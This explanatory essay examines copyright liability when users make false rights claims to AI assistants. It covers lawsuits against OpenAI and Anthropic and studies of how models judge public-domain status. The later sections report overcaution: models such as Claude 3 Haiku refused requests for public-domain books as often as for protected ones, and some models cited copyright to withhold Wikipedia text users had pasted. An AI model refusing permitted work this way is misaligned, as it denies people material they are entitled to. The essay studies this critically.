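In *Olan Mills, Inc. v. Linn Photo Co*, a divided federal appeals court reversed both decisions (Beam, 1994). Beam reasoned that Olan Mills had sent the investigator to help stop the copying, not to approve it. In a footnote, he added that Linn Photo had obtained a waiver only from someone who owned a copy, without asking whether the copyright owner had agreed. A family that buys a portrait owns the print, but the photographer normally keeps the right to reproduce it.

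The indemnity failed because Beam did not accept that the shop had used it in good faith, which requires reasonable conduct as well as honesty. Given the notices on the prints and the studio's earlier complaints, the shop could not reasonably rely on a customer's signature. Beam concluded that Linn Photo had devised the form, without a lawyer's help, to avoid liability. The appeals court ordered judgment for Olan Mills and sent the case back to the trial court to set the damages.

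Judge John Gibson dissented. Olan Mills had told the investigator to sign any release the shop gave him and, if the staff raised the copyright notice, to let them cut the notice off. Gibson thought a company that had authorised this should not be able to disown it. His objection to the trap is reasonable, but it would not help a shop whose customer really was lying, because that customer would have no authority from the studio.

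The court found infringement without asking whether the shop's staff believed what the investigator had signed. Their belief could have affected only the indemnity and the damages. An AI company is in a similar position when a student uploads a scanned textbook with a publisher's notice on the second page and says "it's my book". She may mean only that she bought it. The decision poses less risk to a company whose user pastes in an unmarked poem, because the company has received neither a notice nor a complaint, and relying on the user's word could be reasonable.

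### Clerk or machine

Linn Photo made the copies itself, so the court did not have to decide whether the customer or the shop was the copier. That question is harder to answer when an automatic system makes the copy. American courts require "volitional conduct" for direct infringement, which roughly means that the defendant must have caused the copy, not merely provided equipment that somebody else used.

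In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let customers record programmes on its central computers. A federal appeals court in New York decided that the customer who pressed the button made the recording. It distinguished this from asking a human employee to make a copy, because the employee decides to operate the machine.

An AI assistant resembles both. The user gives it a command, as with the recorder, and no employee sees the request. But the assistant also interprets the request, can refuse it, and provides words the user may never have had. A cable customer chooses from programmes the company is already transmitting, whereas the assistant can produce a song's lyrics because its developer trained it on them.

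Anthropic argues that whoever prompts Claude is the direct infringer, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The publishers reply in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic selected the lyrics as training material and built the system that delivers them. They add that blaming users would punish people for copies "they never requested and could not control". This reply is persuasive when a user asks for an original song and receives somebody else's. It doesn't apply to a user who asks for a particular song and falsely claims to have written it, because she requested the copy and knew the song wasn't hers.

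The publishers' other argument, about Anthropic's choice of training material, still applies to her. That argument wouldn't apply to someone who pastes in a stranger's chapter and asks for a translation, because the user chose the chapter and the model can translate it without having been trained on it. The user then looks more like the person who made the copy, and OpenAI's presumption about supplied content looks safer.

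The presumption still isn't completely safe. The publishers also cite a 2021 ruling about Redbubble, a marketplace that sells goods printed with designs its users upload. The judge held that the company's acts "remain volitional" even though a computer performs each step, because the company designed the software to do this for its own profit. That reasoning would cover an assistant that translates whatever people paste into it.

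### When the user is the infringer

If the user made the copy, the company can still face secondary liability, which is responsibility for someone else's infringement. Its two main forms in copyright law are contributory and vicarious liability. The Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

Record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, over music that its subscribers copied illegally. The Supreme Court decided that a provider is contributorily liable for a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). A copyright owner can prove that intent by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored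 to it. Cox had done neither, since internet access has many lawful uses, and the Court reversed the judgment against it.

The decision was unanimous, but Justice Sotomayor wrote separately. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), she would have kept an older test, under which a person can also be liable for materially contributing to someone else's infringement.

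Judge Eumi Lee applied the older test in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025). Under that test, a company was liable if it knew of a specific infringement and materially contributed to it. The publishers alleged that Anthropic's safeguards against reciting lyrics had alerted it whenever a user asked for them. The judge accepted this, at that early stage, as a plausible reason to infer that Anthropic knew, so the safeguards counted against the company. After *Cox*, such knowledge is no longer enough, and the same safeguards help to show that a company does not intend infringement.

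Under the new test, a company that honestly believed a user's false claim has a good defence to contributory liability. A general assistant is not tailored to infringement just because some people lie to it. The result might differ for an app that advertised free lyrics to anyone who ticked a box marked "I wrote this". OpenAI's published presumption is unlikely to count as encouragement, especially since OpenAI also tells its models to refuse users who reveal an illicit purpose.

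Vicarious liability is a greater risk, because it doesn't require knowledge. A company is vicariously liable if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct and a direct financial interest in it. In *Cox*, an appeals court rejected the vicarious claim, and the Supreme Court later reviewed only contributory liability. An assistant can refuse requests, which suggests that the company behind it is able to supervise what users do. On financial interest, Judge Lee accepted the publishers' allegations that Anthropic receives payment each time its business customers' users request lyrics through its programming interface, and that the availability of lyrics attracts customers. A chat service with a flat monthly fee could argue more convincingly that it gains nothing from one false claim.

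Section 512, which protects websites that respond to takedown notices and counter-notices, probably doesn't protect an AI company whose assistant relies on a user's false claim. The relevant part covers material that a site stores at a user's direction. That could plausibly include an uploaded manuscript, but it is a poor fit for an answer that the company's own model composes.

### Lyrics in Munich

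On 11 November 2025, the regional court in Munich gave a clear ruling on lyrics that a model reproduces from its training data. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and publishers, had sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine German songwriters, including Kristina Bach and Rolf Zuckowski. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of these lyrics in answer to simple requests.

The court held that the German exception for text and data mining covers the copying needed to prepare training data, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. But the model had memorised the lyrics, and the court ruled that this was a further act of reproduction outside the exception. OpenAI had argued that its models learn patterns and do not store texts. The judges thought the lyrics were too long for the model's output to match them by coincidence, according to Heuking (2025), a German law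 firm.

OpenAI argued that the user who writes the prompt produces the output. The judges disagreed, stating that "the defendants, not the users, are responsible for this" (Euronews, 2025). According to a translation of the press release in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, they reasoned that OpenAI had chosen the lyrics as training data, trained the models on them and designed the architecture, while the prompts were simple.

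None of those reasons depends on who the user claims to be. If a user had to invent a story to get past a refusal, OpenAI could argue that she was responsible for the result because she did more than send a simple prompt. But the company would still have trained the model on the song. Under German law, an owner can obtain an order against future copying even if the infringer was not at fault, whereas damages require intent or negligence. An honest belief in the user's claim would therefore help the company only against damages, and only if it had taken enough care in forming that belief.

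The court ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose information and to pay damages, but dismissed a claim that false attributions of altered lyrics had violated the songwriters' personality rights, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The ruling isn't final, and Hogan Lovells' case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists the case as pending before the higher regional court in Munich. In *Like Company v. Google*, a case about Google's chatbot, a Hungarian court has asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a chatbot's provider is responsible when an answer reproduces a newspaper's text. The Court's answers on EU law bind German courts too.

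### The music publishers against Anthropic

Concord, Universal and ABKCO have two cases against Anthropic. The first, filed in October 2023, now concerns 499 songs. Before the court decided whether anyone had infringed, the two sides agreed on safeguards in Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), which Judge Lee signed on 2 January 2025.

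Anthropic promised to keep its existing safeguards against infringing outputs and to apply consistent ones to new models and products. It may change the safeguards as long as they do not become materially less effective. If the publishers find that Claude is still reproducing their lyrics, "in whole or in part", they can notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must then investigate and explain in detail when and how it will fix the problem, or state clearly that it won't. Neither side admits wrongdoing in the agreement, and the judge can enforce it.

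The agreement makes no exception for users who claim to have written a song. If one of these publishers owns the song, printing the lyrics gives the publisher grounds to complain even if the user did write them. This makes the flat ban in Anthropic's September 2026 system prompt easier to understand. But the agreement covers the publishers' lyrics, so it gives Anthropic no reason to refuse a teenager who pastes in a song she wrote last week.

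In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule, without a trial, that Anthropic had infringed by training on the lyrics and by reproducing them in Claude's answers. Anthropic replied in April that the training was fair use, citing two 2025 rulings in favour of AI companies that had trained models on books, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. The publishers respond that the plaintiffs in those cases had not shown any infringing outputs.

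The publishers' evidence about outputs comes largely from their own tests. They report that Claude produced verbatim or nearly verbatim lyrics to all 499 songs when their investigators asked for them. It also produced lyrics in response to dozens of less direct requests. Anthropic objects that the publishers' own agents wrote many of the prompts, much as Linn Photo objected to Olan Mills's investigator. Judge Lee dismissed an earlier version of the secondary claims in March 2025, partly because the complaint referred only to unidentified "users". According to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), she did not decide whether an investigator's prompt could count as infringement by a third party.

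An investigator's test can help prove that a company copies illegally, as it did for Olan Mills. It is less useful for proving that a user infringed, because the investigator acts for the owner, who can't infringe her own copyright. The difference matters less now because the case over outputs depends on whether Anthropic itself made the copies. Anthropic told the court that the publishers had dropped their contributory and vicarious claims the night before it filed its April brief, less than a month after *Cox* made contributory claims much harder to win. *Cox* doesn't account for their dropping the vicarious claim too.

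Judge Lee heard the arguments in late October 2026 and had not ruled by 24 October, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). She called Anthropic's fair-use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The categories do need separate answers because, unlike a user who asks for a named song, one who asks for new lyrics and receives old ones has not chosen what to copy.

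The publishers' second case, from January 2026, covers more than 20,000 songs and seeks over $3 billion. It is mainly about how Anthropic acquired lyrics, allegedly by downloading pirated books, and trained on them. The publishers also claimed that Claude still reproduces their songs. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers’ $3B lyrics suit* reports that in August, Anthropic asked the judge to dismiss this output claim because the complaint contained no examples. Anthropic did not ask her to dismiss the claims about piracy and training.

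In November the judge dismissed claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, but let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The claims about piracy and training presumably remain, since Anthropic had not challenged them. The missing example shows how refusals can help a company in court, because publishers have more trouble finding copies to sue over if Claude reliably declines to recite lyrics.

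Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell filed their own suit on 28 August 2026 against Anthropic, Amodei and its co-founder Benjamin Mann. The suit concerns songwriting, not recordings, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic’s Claude Is Facing the Music Publishers Now* (2026). The publishers allege that Anthropic took lyrics and sheet music from pirate libraries, websites and scanned books and used them to train Claude. They also allege that Claude gives users verbatim lyrics that compete with the originals.

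*Sony and Warner Music sue Anthropic over alleged theft* (Hong, 2026) reports that the publishers are seeking up to $150,000 for each song and $25,000 for each removal of copyright information. The first figure is the statutory maximum for wilful infringement, and the suit refers to tens of thousands of songs. For 10,000 songs, damages would be $1.5 billion at that maximum and $7.5 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 per song. Statutory damages apply to each work, not each copy, so if Anthropic lost on training, accepting a user's false claim about one of the same songs might add little to the total. It could still give the publishers another example to show a jury, and evidence that the company had not learned from earlier suits.

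### What terms of use and indemnities can shift

A user who agrees to an AI company's terms usually promises that she has the rights to what she submits. If she breaks that promise, the company can close her account and perhaps sue her for the loss she caused. A contract can also include an indemnity, as Linn Photo's form did.

Suppose a user promises to cover any losses her requests cause, falsely claims to own a song, and the publisher wins $30,000 from the AI company. The company must pay the publisher and can then try to recover the money from the user, but if she has only $2,000, the company bears the other $28,000. A well-funded business customer is much better able to keep such a promise, which is one reason companies can rely more on statements from publishers and broadcasters than on those from anonymous chat users.

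The terms between the company and the user don't limit the publisher's rights, because the publisher never agreed to them. It can still sue the company, the user or both. The user also can't pass on a permission she never had. A counter-notice can affect an owner who never agreed to it, but only because Congress wrote the procedure into the Copyright Act.

In November 2023 OpenAI offered to defend business customers and pay their costs if someone sued them for copyright infringement over the service's outputs. The terms excluded customers who had no right to use the material they put in, or who knew or should have known that the output infringed. A customer who falsely claimed the right to use a work would therefore probably lose this protection.

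A user's promise can serve as evidence even if it never leads to any payment. A company that asked a clear question about copyright and received a plausible answer can more credibly deny wilful infringement, and perhaps seek the reduction in damages for innocent infringers. Linn Photo's form was poor evidence because it asked about ownership of the photograph rather than the copyright, and because staff relied on the form despite the copyright notices. A better form would ask who created the work, whether that person still has the rights, and who gave permission.

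### What the law implies for the four views

When a user asks for lyrics that the model can recall, the law mostly favors relying on what the model knows about the song over the user's claim. If a court decides that the company makes the copy, the company is fully liable despite the user's false claim, and the claim will reduce the damages less if the song is well known. The company faces no comparable pressure to help an honest songwriter, who generally has no legal right to make an assistant print her lyrics.

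A licence from the real owner is a complete defence for uses within its terms, which is a reason for the service to check with the owner itself. Linn Photo asked the customer for permission when it needed to ask the studio. A service that contacts the publisher, or licenses a whole catalogue, avoids that mistake.

The presumption has more legal support when users supply unmarked drafts, because the user chose the text, the company had no warning, and the owner may be unable to claim statutory damages. It isn't a defence, since a court could still decide that the company infringed copyright by translating a stolen chapter.

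A user's claim does not excuse an infringement just because it was probably true. Even if 97% of claims about pasted drafts are true, the other 3% can still lead to liability. A company can weigh the evidence to decide which risks to take, and when a court sets damages, it considers whether the company acted reasonably.

In the United States, a ruling on who makes the copy when a user asks for a particular song would do the most to settle who is liable. Judge Lee could decide this in the 499-song case, but the decision would bind other courts only if an appeals court upheld it. If the company makes the copy, believing the user is never a defence. If the user makes it, *Cox* protects most companies that believed the user's claim, and their main remaining risk is vicarious liability. A ruling on whether training is fair use would not settle who makes the copy.

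Even a clear answer about lyrics Claude recalls might not extend to text a user supplies. The publishers' investigators asked Claude for lyrics it had learned, so a court would need a different case to decide who is liable when a user pastes in a stranger's manuscript, claims to have written it and asks for a translation.

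## How well models can judge copyright status themselves

Under Anthropic's rule on lyrics, Claude relies on its own information about a work's date and ignores what the user says. This helps only where the model's information is better than the user's, as it may be for public-domain status.

### The words of *Turandot*

A singer might ask for the Italian words of "Nessun dorma", an aria from Puccini's *Turandot*, and say they are in the public domain. Giuseppe Adami, who died in 1946, and Renato Simoni, who died in 1952, wrote the opera's text, which appeared in 1926.

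For a singer in New York, the model needs only the publication date. The American term of 95 years ran out at the end of 2021, so the libretto has been free there since 1 January 2022. For a singer in Milan, the model needs to know when the last surviving author died, because countries in the European Union protect a text for 70 years after that death. Simoni died in 1952, so the libretto did not become free in Milan until 1 January 2023, and the singer's claim would have been false there throughout 2022, when it was already true in New York.

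A model can easily get the wrong date here from correct facts. If it counted from Puccini's death in 1924, it would get 1995 as the year the words left copyright. If it used Adami's death but missed Simoni's, it would get 2017. Lawyers could also disagree about whether Franco Alfano, who completed the score after Puccini died and lived until 1954, counts as a composer of the opera. EU law now gives an opera's words and music a single term, based on whichever of the composer and librettists lived longest, so if Alfano counts, the words stayed under copyright until the end of 2024. Either way, they are out of copyright now, and the model can print the aria in both cities.

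The American cutoff also moves every January, but the text a model learned from doesn't change. *A Massive Scale Semantic Similarity Dataset of Historical English* (2023) gives the cutoff as 1928, and *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a collection of free text for training models, gives 1929 as the cutoff for 2024. Both were right for their year. In *SHIELD*, a study of how language models handle copyright, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) give 1924, which was five years out of date. In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) give 1931, which is right for 2026. A model trained on all four papers would have seen four different cutoffs. It would do better to subtract 95 from the current year. A company could put that formula in the system prompt where Anthropic put the fixed year 1929.

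### American books that nobody renewed

The copyright status of an American book published from 1931 to 1963 depends on renewal as well as publication date. A book published in those years with a copyright notice stayed protected after the first 28 years only if someone filed a renewal. If no one did, the book is now in the public domain in the United States, even if it is famous. Renewal no longer matters for works published from 1964 onwards.

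Suppose a user wants a chapter of an American gardening manual from 1950 and says nobody renewed the copyright. The renewal was due in 1977 or 1978. The US Copyright Office published its *Catalog of Copyright Entries* until 1978, and its online database covers the years since, so a careful search for this book has to include both.

A model is unlikely to have learned in training whether a work's copyright was renewed, because a renewal is one line in a catalogue and a missing renewal isn't recorded at all. Models' recall is patchy even for film plots, which people write about far more than copyright renewals. Bamman and colleagues wrote 779 multiple-choice questions about 61 popular old films and put them to three leading models, giving only each film's title and year. The models answered 39% to 41% correctly, when guessing would give about 25%.

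Bamman and colleagues wanted films that they could share without a legal challenge, but they report that there is no known registry of public-domain works, so they had to check renewals themselves. They extracted the registrations and renewals for films from the official records, matched them by registration number, and excluded every film with a match. They then reviewed the remaining films by hand and compared titles, since a scanning error or typo in a number can hide a renewal. Finally, they removed any film based on a novel or story that was still under copyright. Nobody renewed the copyright in *It's a Wonderful Life*, for example, but the owner of the original story renewed the story's copyright. Bamman and colleagues still describe the films that passed these checks only as "likely" to be in the public domain.

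Language models can do much of the reading of copyright records. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes a project that uses records digitised by the New York Public Library to find books whose copyright was not renewed. A language model extracted the details from each entry, getting 96.58% of titles and 97.20% of registration numbers right. It did worse on authors and dates, but mistakes there can't make a protected book look out of copyright. A renewal is missed only if both the title and the number are wrong, which the project estimates happens for 0.09% of books, or about 380 out of 424,059.

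That estimate assumes the two kinds of error are independent, but a badly printed entry could easily cause errors in both the title and the number. If every wrong number came with a wrong title, the rate would be 2.8%, or almost 12,000 books. The true rate is probably between these two estimates, and even 2.8% would be low enough for many of the requests an assistant receives.

The renewal rule also has an exception for foreign books. In 1996 the United States restored copyright in most foreign works that had lost it because they weren't renewed, provided they were still protected in their home countries. A British gardening manual from 1950 is therefore probably still under copyright in the United States even if nobody ever renewed it. A model that relied only on the lack of a renewal record would wrongly conclude that the manual was in the public domain.

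### Old works in new translations

A user who says that the *Odyssey* is in the public domain is right about Homer's Greek and Samuel Butler's 1900 English translation, but wrong about Emily Wilson's 2017 translation. A translation has its own copyright, which starts with the translator's work, so the age of the original doesn't determine whether the translation is still under copyright. The same applies to English translations of "Nessun dorma".

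When the assistant recalls the text, it can choose an old translation, provided that it keeps the versions apart. A model that has learned a dozen translations of the same passage may begin with Butler's and drift into a newer one. When the user pastes the text, the model has to recognise whose translation it is. It might recognise Wilson's much-quoted opening, but it is unlikely to recognise a page from the middle of a little-known translation of Livy.

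Experiments have mostly avoided the problem of translations. Mueller, Görge and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs and Memorization*, tested only books written in English because translations of a book differ from one another much more than editions do. Liu and colleagues briefly mention that translations may have separate copyrights, but their English-only test set includes Stendhal's French novel *The Red and the Black* among the books free of copyright. Their list gives only the title, so a reader can't tell whether the translation they used was under copyright.

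### Asking models for books that are free

Both of these studies tested models with requests for protected books and for free ones. If a model can judge copyright status, it should refuse requests for protected books much more often than requests for free ones.

Liu and colleagues assembled 50 copyrighted books, 100 books and 100 poems in the public domain, and the lyrics of 100 of the most-streamed songs on Spotify. They made two requests for each text. One asked for it directly, for example by requesting the first 100 words of a book by title and author. The other gave the model the first 50 words and let it continue. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I apologize" or if a safety filter blocked it.

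Mueller and colleagues used 20 books protected by copyright and 20 free of it, most of them very well known. They wrote 29 kinds of request, such as asking for a full first chapter or for the passage that introduces a character, and always asked for as much text as possible. They labelled at least 260 answers per model by hand for each group of books.

| Test | Model | Refused, protected books | Refused, free books |
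|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 75% |
| Liu and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 17% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10% | 3.5% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 49% | 2% |
| Mueller and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96% | 91% |
| Mueller and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 19% |
| Mueller and colleagues | Llama 2 (70B) | 44% | 12% |

In tests by Liu and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku refused requests for public-domain books exactly as often as requests for protected ones, so its refusals did not indicate whether a book was protected. It refused every direct request for the opening of a public-domain book, and 81% of requests for public-domain poems. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused requests for public-domain books more often than requests for protected ones. GPT-4o did best, refusing requests for protected books about 25 times as often as requests for public-domain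 ones. It refused 98% of direct requests for protected books, but only 49% of all requests for them, because half the requests gave it an opening passage to continue instead of asking for the text directly.

GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 3.5% of requests for free books in one test and 91% in the other. The tests may have used different versions of the model, and a request for 100 words is easier to grant than one for as much text as possible. Either way, a single refusal rate for a model means little unless we know how the requests were worded.

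Mueller and colleagues also counted how much text each model reproduced, ignoring matches of 160 characters or fewer. Across all requests, GPT-4 reproduced 775 characters per protected book and 33,034 per free book, while GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced 62 and 2,716. The ratio of protected to free text is 0.023 for both models, but a low ratio is poor evidence that a model can tell which books are protected. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused nearly every request, and a small model called Alpaca scored 0.022 without ever citing copyright as a reason to refuse. Alpaca had probably memorised more of the free books, which appear all over the web.

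OpenAI's updates to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 both reduced copying from copyrighted books, but only the GPT-4 update did so without also reducing output from public-domain books such as *Moby-Dick*. Between the June and November 2023 versions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's output from copyrighted books fell by 98% and its output from public-domain books fell by 89%. GPT-4's output from copyrighted books fell by 77%, while its output from public-domain books rose by 42%.

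Most of the free books in these tests were easy to judge. Many of Liu and colleagues' books came from a list of the best books of the nineteenth century, and the status of a book like *Middlemarch* doesn't depend on a copyright renewal or an author's recent death. One of their free poems, William Carlos Williams's "This Is Just to Say", is harder to judge. It was published in 1934, so whether it is free in the United States depends on formalities such as renewal.

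Liu and colleagues also tested models on 20 books whose copyright status varies by country. One was *Gone with the Wind*, which has been in the public domain in the European Union since 2020 but stays under copyright in the United States until the end of 2031. GPT-4o refused 80% of the direct requests for these books, compared with 5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They call this a huge improvement but say it is debatable whether a model should print such books. They suggest that companies could use the reader's location, as Netflix does to decide which films to show.

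Companies have since replaced all these models several times. The results show that some models very often refused requests for works that were free to use, while others of the same period largely avoided this. They don't give a refusal rate for Claude Fable 5.2 or any other current model.

### Refusals that don't follow from the facts

Mueller and colleagues observed that GPT-4 sometimes gave the correct publication date of an old book but still misclassified the book as under copyright. The error was in applying the date, so more knowledge wouldn't have fixed it.

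Something similar happened when researchers supplied the text themselves. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) wrote "repeat after me:" and pasted in a Wikipedia article. They did this with 3,121 articles about every two weeks. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Most refusals had nothing to do with copyright, but some cited it, even though Wikipedia's licence lets anyone copy its articles on certain conditions. OpenAI's presumption about supplied content should have covered these requests too.

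One of those conditions, that anyone who republishes a Wikipedia article must credit the source, gives the models a partial excuse for withholding text. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) argues that a model which leaves out the credit infringes the licence. A model should therefore add a line naming Wikipedia, but the requirement is a poor reason to withhold an article from someone who has just pasted it in.

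Copyright may not have caused these refusals. The reason GPT-4.1 gave most often was an article's length, yet on more than 380 occasions it repeated an article longer than one it had refused for that reason. For 173 articles, it refused to repeat the text in one round and repeated it in another. Users therefore can't assume that a model has examined an article's copyright status when it cites copyright in a refusal.

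Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, looked inside models for the causes of such behaviour. They compared the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, with that of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their method breaks this activity down into thousands of "features", patterns that tend to appear with a particular subject or behaviour, and reserves some for each model alone. One feature that they found only in OpenAI's model, without having looked for it, was active on text about copyright.

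To test whether this feature affected refusals, they changed its strength while the model was answering. They used 30 requests for famous protected works and 30 harmless questions, and another model graded the answers. When they strengthened the feature, the model refused to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright. When they weakened it, the model stopped refusing requests for protected works, but its answers became less coherent and it mostly invented the text.

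The experiment suggests that this model's tendency to refuse over copyright is partly separate from its knowledge of the work. Nothing about the sandwich recipe had changed, and the model recalled lyrics no better when it stopped refusing. This would explain how a model can date a book correctly and still withhold it. But the evidence comes from one fairly small model under artificial conditions, and Jiralerspong and Bricken did not test whether the same feature causes ordinary mistakes about free books.

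Researchers who study copyright refusals mistakenly included the first line of *The Great Gatsby* in their list of protected works. The novel was published in 1925 and has been in the public domain in the United States since 2021. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) classifies it correctly. If these researchers can misclassify one of the best-known American novels, a user who makes the same mistake is probably not lying.

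### Looking up the answer

An assistant that can search doesn't have to rely on memory. In 2024, Liu and colleagues built an early version of such an assistant, which first checks whether a request or an answer matches text in a database of protected works. If it does, the system looks up the work's status and, if the work is protected, shows the model examples of how to decline. With this system, GPT-4o's refusal rate for requests for protected books rose from 49% to 100%, and Llama 3's rose from 5% to 95%.

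The system made no difference to requests for free works, and Claude 3 Haiku still wrongly refused 75% of those for books. The database contained only protected works, so requests for free books never triggered a look-up. The unchanged figures therefore don't show that the look-up was accurate.

The look-up was also crude. It counted a book as free if Project Gutenberg, a library of more than 75,000 free e-books, had a copy. Otherwise, it gave a search-based model from Perplexity only the title and author and asked for the book's copyright status. For the *Odyssey*, the answer would be right for Homer's original but wouldn't cover Wilson's translation. The look-up also ignored the user's country, which matters because Project Gutenberg follows American law. The request to Perplexity's model included a sample answer filled in as "Public Domain", which could have biased the model towards that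 answer.

Errors in a look-up matter because models tend to follow its results. In another test, Liu and colleagues told three models that copyright-free books were under copyright. Llama 2 then refused 64% of the requests, Llama 3 refused 96% and Mistral refused all of them. None of the three had refused more than 4% before. A wrong entry in the database would therefore override whatever the model had learned about *Great Expectations*.

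A better look-up would start with the edition and the country, then use the source that fits the question. For American books from before 1931, a library catalogue is enough. *The Common Pile v0.1* used the catalogue of HathiTrust, a shared digital library, to select old American books by date. For later books, Stanford University has a database of copyright renewals for books published from 1923 to 1963. The Copyright Office's catalogue is harder to use because it lists registrations rather than current status and doesn't clearly separate works from editions.

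Nobody needs to repeat these searches for every user. A company could look up a popular song once and store the year its copyright ends in each country. Storing "protected" or "free" would be worse, since some of those answers become wrong every January.

### Which claims a model could check

A user's claim is useful to an assistant that can search, even if the assistant doesn't believe it. If a user says "it's from 1950 and nobody renewed it," the assistant knows which records to search.

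| The user's claim | What settles it | What the assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| It came out before 1931 (user in the US) | The publication date | Recall the date for a famous work, or search a library catalogue |
| The authors all died before 1956 (user in the EU) | The last author's death | Search for every author, including co-authors |
| Nobody renewed this American book from 1931 to 1963 | The renewal records | Search by title and number, then check for earlier versions and foreign publication |
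| This is an old translation | The translator and the date of that version | Ask which edition it is, or read the title page |
| The author released it under an open licence | The licence itself | Read the licence at the source and follow its conditions |
| This American book from before 1978 had no copyright notice | The original copies | Very little, unless the user supplies a reliable scan |

The organist's claim about the 1887 hymn is one of the easiest to check. A catalogue entry for the hymnal would settle in seconds whether the hymn is still in copyright in the United States. If she is in Europe, the answer depends on when the author died. The assistant may not find that out, but an author who was 20 in 1887 would have had to live past 88 for the hymn to still be in copyright now.

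Checking the gardening manual takes more work, and the result is less certain. If the assistant finds a renewal, it should decline to recite the chapter. If it finds none, it has good evidence for the user's claim, as long as it searched both sets of records and the book first appeared in the United States. It could then print the chapter and say what it had checked. A user who planned to publish a new edition would need a person to review the records, as Bamman and colleagues did for their films.

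Some claims can't be checked even with perfect search. A 1962 pamphlet may survive only in somebody's attic, with no database recording whether its first printing had a copyright notice. The copyright status of an anonymous European text from the 1940s may depend on whether its author ever came forward. If a user pastes a translation that names no translator and matches nothing online, the assistant can't identify the version that the user says is free to use. In such cases the assistant has to decide based on the user's word and how much harm a mistake would do.

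## How models respond to statements about rights and permission

When a search can't settle whether a user has the rights, it matters a lot how models respond to what people say about rights. Researchers have mostly tested statements that count against the user, such as a copyright notice on a pasted page. Experiments on statements in the user's favour have covered subjects such as computer security and insurance claims, but not copyright.

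### Copyright notices on pasted text

A student who uploads a scanned textbook usually uploads the publisher's copyright notice with it. Xu, Li and colleagues tested whether such notices change what models do in *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* (2024). They asked six models to repeat, extract from, paraphrase or translate passages of 100 to 1,000 words from books, film scripts, news articles and software documentation. Each passage came in three versions: with its original notice, with the words "All Rights Reserved" and with no notice. They also reworded each request many times, for a total of 43,200 queries.

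Most of the six models rarely refused. GPT-4 Turbo copied less when a passage said "All Rights Reserved", and slightly less again with the full original notice. The other five models behaved almost the same with either notice or none. GPT-4 Turbo also copied less when the request itself called the passage "copyrighted" or warned the model not to follow instructions about copyrighted content.

Xu, Li and colleagues treat refusal as the better outcome throughout. But under OpenAI's presumption about supplied content, a model should translate a pasted chapter whether or not it has a copyright notice. Removing the notice also didn't make any of these passages free to use, because copyright in modern works doesn't depend on a notice. So a model that behaves the same with and without one isn't necessarily making a mistake.

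### Notices in pictures of text

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, ran a similar experiment on 12 models that read images. They showed the models excerpts from 250 sources, including bestselling books and popular songs, and gave them the same four tasks. Some excerpts had no notice, and others had one either in the image or in the accompanying text. The table gives refusal rates for some of the models in the two studies.

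| Test | Model | Repeat | Extract | Paraphrase | Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted text, 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 53% | 5% | 0% | 19% |
| Pasted text, 2024 | Llama 3 (70B) | 22% | 12% | 14% | 4% |
| Pasted text, 2024 | Mistral 7B | 2% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Images without a notice, 2025 | GPT-4o | 91% | 53% | 8% | 95% |
| Images without a notice, 2025 | GPT-4o mini | 69% | 2% | 6% | 12% |
| Images without a notice, 2025 | Claude 3.7 | 22% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
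| Images without a notice, 2025 | Gemini 2.0 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

GPT-4o refused almost every request to translate but hardly any requests to paraphrase. This pattern is poorly suited to protecting authors, because a writing-group member who wanted to pass off a friend's chapters as his own would ask for a paraphrase.

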